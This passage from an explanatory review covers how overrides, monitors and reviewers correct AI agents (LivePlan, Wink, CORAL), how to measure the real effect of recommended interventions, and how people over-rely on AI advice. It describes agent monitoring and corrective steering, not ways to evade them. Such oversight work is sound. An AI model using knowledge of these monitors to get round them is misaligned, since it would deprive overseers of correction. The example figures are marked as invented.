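Effects also varied by tool in ToolSandbox, where agents operate a simulated phone. With GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that turns a date into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). That tool is a good candidate for review, but it stands out among 49 overlapping groups, a few of which would probably do so by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate randomized trial.

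The design measures net effects, so it can't separate recoveries from disruptions. A gain of 2 points could mean 2 recoveries per 100 runs and no disruptions, or 12 recoveries and 10 disruptions.

### Why the two studies may differ

The overrides may have had different effects because the critic only signaled that failure was likely, whereas the reviewer could examine a call and approve or replace it. An agent that had already found the right answer could easily respond to the critic's warning by changing it, as Qwen-3-8B did with "Gweilo". Approving correct calls should keep *d* low, and replacing wrong ones without relying on the agent to find the correction should raise *r*.

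Neither study tests this hypothesis, and the studies also differed in other ways. The reviewer was much stronger than the agents it checked, while the critic was much smaller than its agents. The shop had a written policy to check calls against, and HotPotQA had nothing similar. A direct test would use the same critic to flag actions, then randomly send the agent either a bare warning or a stronger model's replacement action.

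Vasudev and colleagues tried a longer message that the agent's own model wrote about the task and the flagged action. Compared with the standard warning, it raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without overrides, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 36.7% to 24.7%. So a longer message isn't enough, at least when the same model writes it. This fits the weak results for self-simulation.

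A reevaluation loop falls between the two designs. When it rejects an intervention, it reports the forecast and the shortfall, which is more than a warning, but the agent's own proposer still has to find a replacement.

### Corrections to coding agents

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the content of an override. Its system, LivePlan, monitors an agent as it fixes reported bugs in real software. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect signs of trouble, such as repeating an action or submitting a fix without testing it. It then prompts a stronger LLM to suggest the next step, and it can block the most worrying actions.

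On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan raised DeepSeek-V3's success from 22% to 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 13% to 28% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 53% to 58%. The researchers also compared it with other overrides. These are the totals for the three agents:

| Override | Failures recovered | Successes disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message when a rule detects trouble | 68 | 44 |
| Advice from a stronger model every five steps | 99 | 44 |
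| Advice from a stronger model when a rule detects trouble (LivePlan) | 92 | 11 |
| Complete new plan from a stronger model, then a rerun | 63 | 60 |

The generic messages and LivePlan use the same rules to detect trouble, so the comparison suggests that specific advice from a stronger model helps. Timing also matters, because advice every five steps disrupted four times as many successes as LivePlan did. A stronger model isn't enough by itself. One of the complete new plans sent the agent to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

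These counts also depend on luck. Judging by the reported success rates, about 40 of the successes would have become failures if the three agents had simply been run again. The generic messages may therefore have disrupted very little, while LivePlan seems to have prevented some chance failures. On bugs with the same outcome in two ordinary runs, LivePlan's gains were smaller, at 7, 10 and 3 points instead of 12, 15 and 5.

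LivePlan also helped an agent that already did well. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 bugs, MiniMax-M2.5 fixed 74% on its own. LivePlan recovered 28 of its 129 failures and disrupted 7 of its 371 successes. That makes *r* 22% and *d* 2%, so the threshold is 8%, well below the 26% failure rate.

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier monitor on 86 runs that repeatedly got into trouble. The monitor sent only template messages and sometimes discarded the last step. Success rose from 12% to 35% with DeepSeek-R1, from 9% to 22% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 11% to 18% with Devstral. These gains amount to about ten bugs in total.

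The comparison was also biased toward the monitor. Without the monitor, a bug counted as fixed only if every repeated run fixed it. Even if the monitor had no effect, an agent that fixes a bug half the time would pass a single monitored run 50% of the time but two unmonitored runs only 25% of the time.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic corrections on Meta's coding assistant in everyday use. An LLM periodically reviews the agent's run without pausing it, and adds guidance if the agent is ignoring instructions, looping or misusing tools. The system ran on half of the traffic for 15 days. Those sessions had significantly fewer failed tool calls, used less text and needed fewer corrections from engineers than sessions without it. These measures don't establish that the finished code was correct.

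Wink's reported recovery rate of about 90% is weaker evidence than this comparison. An LLM judge counted a recovery when the problem stopped and the agent made progress in the next 15 steps. Some agents would have stopped looping without help, and a run can stop looping and still fail.

### Choosing which recommendations to recheck

A company that rechecks only the recommendations that look wrong may still recheck some that it can't improve. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, therefore predict both whether something is wrong and whether a correction would help. They gave an ALFWorld agent outdated or missing observations, then continued each run from the same point with and without a fresh look at the room.

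From these pairs, they trained models to estimate the chance that the agent had received a bad observation, its chance of success without a fresh look (*p0*) and its chance with one (*p1*). Their program orders a fresh look only if an error is likely, failure is likely and this score is high enough:

```
score = (1 - p0) × p1 - λ × p0 × (1 - p1)
```

With λ = 1, the score is simply p1 − p0. A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding harm. On new tasks, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, or nine more successes in 300 runs, and the program left every run with correct observations alone. The gain is small, and the researchers created the errors themselves, but the same approach would suit a company with enough cases:

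1. Group recommendations by what the company knows before the recheck, such as the type of change and the cost of a failure.
2. Fix what the reviewer sees and may do. Let it approve a recommendation, replace it or ask for missing information, and give it data that the agent lacks. Keep the original so the company can return to it.
3. Within each group, choose at random which recommendations to recheck, and record the odds. Test expensive or irreversible changes in a simulator instead.
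4. Compare the outcomes. In a simulator, run each case with and without the recheck, plus once more without it to measure luck.
5. Recheck a group only if the expected saving exceeds the cost. Shrink the estimates first, and confirm the choice on new cases.
6. Keep rechecking at random in a small share of cases, and repeat the test when the agent or reviewer changes.

If a disruption costs as much as any other failure, the expected saving is the change in success times the loss from a failure. With invented figures:

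| Recommendation | *p* | *r* | *d* | Change in success | Loss from a failure | Saving per recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reminders | 40% | 50% | 5% | +17 points | $200 | $34 |
| Order cut-offs | 40% | 50% | 10% | +14 points | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| Van routes | 10% | 30% | 10% | −6 points | $5,000 | −$300 |

If a recheck costs $100, the company should recheck only the order cut-offs. Rechecking reminders gains more points but too little money to cover the cost, and rechecking van routes does harm because the agent is already so good at them.

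Detecting the 14-point gain for cut-offs would take about 350 recommendations, half of them rechecked. Delivery companies don't change their cut-offs that often, so a company would have to rely on simulated cases. Until it has them, it could recheck every cut-off recommendation, because so much money is at stake. A manager could then compare the original with the replacement, instead of the check overriding the agent automatically.

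## Comparing the prediction with what happened

Once a manager approves the earlier order cut-off, the company can find out whether it works. Passing the check means only that the predictor's estimate reached 5 points. The real effect could be 6 points, 1 point or an increase in lateness.

Watching the late rate afterward isn't enough either, because the end of a holiday rush could lower it from 25% to 19% even if the cut-off had no effect.

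### Three ways to measure the effect

The most reliable way to check a predicted impact is a randomised rollout, because random assignment removes confounding. For expediting, a computer could decide at random whether to expedite each order. A depot can't easily run two cut-offs at once, so the computer would randomly assign each depot the old or new cut-off time each week.

The main obstacle is the number of orders. The company handled 2,000 last year, or about 300 in 8 weeks. Suppose 25% of one half arrive late and 19% of the other half, a measured impact of 6 points:

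| Orders in each group | Time needed | 95% interval for the impact |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 weeks | −3 to 15 points |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 2.4 to 9.6 points |
| 13,000 | 13 years | 5 to 7 points |

A year of data would rule out zero impact, but not an impact below the target. These intervals apply if a coin flip assigns each order. Assigning whole depots week by week would make them wider, because orders from the same depot and week share weather and staff.

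In a staged rollout, the four depots move to the earlier cut-off on different dates, in random order. The depots still waiting indicate the effect of the season alone. Every depot eventually gets the change, which may make managers more willing to accept this design. But four depots can start in only 24 orders, so even the most favorable result would occur by chance 1 time in 24. If the depots start in two pairs, that chance rises to 1 in 6. This design can therefore detect only a large and consistent fall.

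If a manager has already picked a depot, the company can still use the others as a comparison group. Suppose lateness falls from 27% to 18% at the chosen depot and from 24% to 20% elsewhere. The estimated impact is (27 − 18) − (24 − 20) = 5 percentage points, assuming the chosen depot would otherwise have improved by the same 4 points as the rest. That assumption is doubtful if the manager picked the depot after an unusually bad month, because the depot would probably have recovered anyway.

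### A field experiment with benefit payments

*What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (Dees, de Leoni et al., 2019) describes a system that predicted a problem fairly well but didn't measurably reduce it. UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, has to reclaim money from about 4% of its 300,000 recipients each month. Most of these overpayments occur because recipients report the wrong income on a monthly form. They have to enter their "social security wages", which differ from both gross and take-home pay.

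The researchers trained a model on the records of 73,153 past recipients to find people at risk. UWV's staff then chose the intervention in brainstorming sessions. They considered checking the forms themselves or asking employers for faster information, but decided to explain the form to recipients, using e-mail to keep costs low.

The experiment ran from August to October 2017 at the Amsterdam branch. The system scored 35,812 recipients and e-mailed the 6,747 whose predicted risk was above 80%. Another 51,038 recipients formed the control group. Overpayments occurred in 3.8% of the first group and 4.0% of the control group, but the difference wasn't significant.

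The 10% of recipients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 19% of overpayments, about twice the share expected from a random selection. Dees and colleagues therefore attribute the failure mostly to the e-mail. It may have been unclear or badly timed, and only 294 people clicked on its links.

Those 294 had the highest overpayment rate, 10.9%, compared with 6.2% among people who opened the e-mail without clicking. About three quarters of the people who clicked had other income, which makes the form harder, and UWV had overpaid half of them before, so the higher rate doesn't show that the linked pages caused mistakes. The same confounding made expediting look harmful.

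The experiment is weaker evidence against the e-mail than it seems. Only 19% of the experimental group were sent one, so comparing the two whole groups dilutes any effect about fivefold. The 95% interval for the overall difference is roughly −0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, so the e-mail could still have prevented an overpayment for 2 in every 100 people on the mailing list. Randomising the e-mail among high-risk recipients would have given a much clearer answer.

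A predicted impact requires two forecasts, one of what will happen without the intervention and one of what will happen with it. The model predicted only who would be overpaid if nothing changed. Nobody forecast how many overpayments would remain after an e-mail. A delivery agent that can identify the orders most likely to be late is also missing the second forecast, because some of those orders will be late whatever the company does. Dees and colleagues now recommend checking past records before an experiment, in this case to see whether people who got help with the form had fewer overpayments.

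### Agents that learn from live tests

Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe an agent that measures the effect of each decision before making the next one. Meta uses it to adjust live recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. Every three days, the surrounding program runs the same steps:

1. It collects statistics on each part of the system and retrieves the last three cycles from memory. The memory holds earlier statistics, the LLM's past assessments, and past settings with their measured effects.
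2. A tool estimates the effect of the last change. It uses an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions, when one is available. Otherwise it compares the periods before and after the change.
3. The LLM proposes an adjustment to each part, with a reason and a confidence of high, medium or low.
4. If the proposal exceeds the budget, an optimizer replaces it with the closest settings that don't.
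5. The program applies the settings, and their measured effect goes into memory.

The LLM can choose only from a fixed range of adjustments, automatic checks limit the size of each change, and a person supervises the system.

On a video service, CORAL divided a fixed budget among the sources that supply candidate videos. Its first proposal slightly raised watch time but not the number of viewing sessions. Its second moved more of the budget, overcorrected, and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. On another service, CORAL saved millions of dollars a year by giving some groups of users cheaper processing. A second round extended this to more groups and increased the savings by 44%, with no significant change in engagement.

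The failed second round supports measuring results, because the A/B test gave the agent a reason to change course. But CORAL doesn't forecast the size of an effect or require a proposal to reach a target before it goes live, so it is closer to replanning than to a reevaluation loop. This approach suits small changes that the agent can reverse in three days. It would be a poor way to choose an order cut-off that could lose customers worth $50,000, and a three-day cycle could easily miss customers who leave slowly. Azhar and colleagues also don't compare CORAL with a version without memory, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

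In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a similar agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The agent's fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% (confidence interval 2.4% to 7.3%), compared with 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%) for a strategy tuned by experts. The intervals overlap, so the agent's lead could be due to chance. The 4.8% is also the best of five results, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. Short tests are noisy even at this scale. A one-day test of the first strategy, on 10% of the traffic, gave an interval of −3.4% to 5.6%.

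### Filling in the missing outcomes

A company that can't run many live tests can test its loop on past cases, but its log contains only the results of the actions people took. SimBank provides the results of other actions by rerunning a case with a different action and the same random numbers, though it is only a partly realistic model of a bank.

*ProCause* (De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt, 2025) instead estimates the missing outcomes from a real log. It trains neural networks to predict the range of outcomes for each combination of case and action. To score a policy, it finds the action the policy would have chosen in each past case and draws an outcome from the predicted range. It averages across three kinds of network, because nobody can tell from the log which one best predicts unobserved outcomes.

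The researchers tested ProCause in SimBank, where they could calculate the true results. The average of the three networks was the most consistent option. Estimated policy rankings generally agreed with the true rankings for setting interest rates, but only weakly for deciding when to contact headquarters. As confounding increased, the estimated outcomes became less accurate, though the rankings didn't consistently get worse. A company can use a good ranking to choose the better of two candidates, but not to determine whether either one reaches 5 points.

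ProCause's outcomes also resembled the real ones in two logs of loan applications. That test covers only actions that people took, because the outcomes of other actions are unknown.

The method depends on four assumptions. Three also applied to the delivery log: it records every confounder (ignorability), every kind of order had some chance of each action (positivity), and expediting one order doesn't delay another (no interference). The fourth is that "expedited" in the log means the same service the company would use now (consistency).

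De Moor and colleagues describe these assumptions as untestable, though a company can at least check its log for missing actions. For example, if no depot has tried an earlier cut-off, ProCause has no data from which to learn its effect.

The tool that scores a method shouldn't also help train it. In one SimBank test with a heavily confounded log, RealCause, the older evaluation tool, estimated a method's average gain at 225%, when the true gain was 20%. RealCause had generated part of that method's training data, so the method and its evaluator probably shared many errors. The scores also varied greatly between runs.

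### Logging results and correcting forecasts

The company should save each forecast before the intervention starts, along with the version of the predictor and the number of candidates it tried. Afterward it adds the measured impact, the interval and the method of measurement. Suppose the log contains these six interventions, all of which passed the check (the figures are invented):

| Intervention | Predicted impact | Measured impact |
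|---|---|---|
| Second packing shift | 5 | 5.0 |
| Weekly van inspections | 6 | 2.0 |
| New loading order | 6 | 4.5 |
| Extra van on Fridays | 7 | 5.0 |
| Address checks | 8 | 3.5 |
| Evening deliveries | 10 | 7.0 |

The averages are 7 points predicted and 4.5 measured. Fitting a straight line by least squares gives

```
slope     = sum of (predicted - 7) × (measured - 4.5)
            / sum of (predicted - 7)²
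          = 8 / 16 = 0.5
intercept = 4.5 - 0.5 × 7 = 1

corrected forecast = 1 + 0.5 × predicted impact
```

If the forecasts needed no correction, the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0. A slope of 0.5 means that each extra point of predicted impact came with only half a point of actual impact. The shrinking formula for accepting candidates, which reduced the cut-off's forecast from 6 points to 4, makes the same correction but uses assumed error sizes instead of measured results.

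For a forecast of 10, the line predicts a result of 6. Subtracting the average overstatement of 2.5 points would be a mistake, because it would give 7.5.

Six results are far too few to trust the slope, which has a 95% interval of −0.6 to 1.6. With the prediction errors assumed earlier and 1,000 orders in each group, the company would need about 55 accepted interventions to estimate the slope to within 0.5. It would need only about a dozen interventions if it also measured candidates that the loop had rejected, because the forecasts would then cover a wider range. This is a good reason to try a few cheap rejected candidates, such as the staff reminders.

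Even a dozen year-long trials is too many for a company with 2,000 orders a year. It could start the log with the past interventions it used to test the predictor, if it has sound measurements of their effects. Until the log grows, the correction is a rough guide. The company should also record interventions it abandoned, and refit the line when it replaces the predictor.

Jiang and colleagues compared an LLM's scores for proposed strategies with the results of live tests. The correlation was 0.67, and a strategy that improved the main metric had an 87% chance of outscoring one that didn't. The scores can help a company decide what to test first, but they are ratings, so it would still need to fit a line like the one above to convert them into expected effects. The agent gives uncertain results less weight in its memory, which reduces the influence of a lucky one-day test.

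### What the person approving it should see

A manager who sees only "impact 6 points, check passed" has no way to tell how much the result depends on the search and the predictor. A more useful summary (again invented) would be:

```
Recommendation:  earlier order cut-off at all depots
Forecast:        19% late with it, 25% without
Impact:          6 points predicted, 4 after correction, target 5
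Likely range:    2 to 6 points; 1 in 4 chance of reaching 5
Predictor:       warehouse simulator, no second predictor
Attempts:        2, with no earlier searches
Rejected:        staff reminders (2 points predicted)
Not tested:      whether customers accept the earlier time;
                 whether the vans have room for the extra parcels
```

The likely range assumes the same 2-point prediction error as before. With this summary, the manager might approve a trial at two depots instead of changing all four.

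More information doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants could also explore explanations, such as how the AI's answer would change if the applicant's details were different. They did this through either a dashboard or a conversation. The table compares three of the study's five groups:

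| | Advice only | Dashboard | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |

The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Participants had five types of explanation, so the study can't isolate the effect of the what-if questions. In a separate 2026 study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, what-if explanations that gave ranges of values improved people's understanding of the AI and made them rely on it more.

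Experts can correct some bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI system ranked the possible treatments by predicted death rate. Physicians without advice chose a treatment that an expert panel had rated best 47% of the time. Those who saw one recommended treatment did so 56% of the time, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.077). If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so only 32% of the time, so they didn't accept it blindly. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment.

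Bad recommendations influenced physicians' choices. Physicians chose the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose them 4% of the time, down from 16%. A list of rejected candidates could mislead a manager in the same way, so it should include each candidate's forecast and its uncertainty.

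A displayed confidence level can make people think an answer has been checked more than it has. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer. Others read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right or the share of it that was accurate. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people perceived an answer, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. "Check passed" is also easy to misread as a sign of more checking than took place, and "simulated, not yet tried at any depot" would be harder to misunderstand.

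*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people saw disclaimers, highlighted uncertainty or less direct advice. Each reduced over-reliance on the AI in some conditions but generally didn't help people tell when to rely on it. Giving specific reasons why the AI could be wrong may work better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such reasons reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

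The company can test its summary by giving managers past recommendations with known results, including some that failed. If managers approve the failures as often as the successes, the summary isn't helping them judge.
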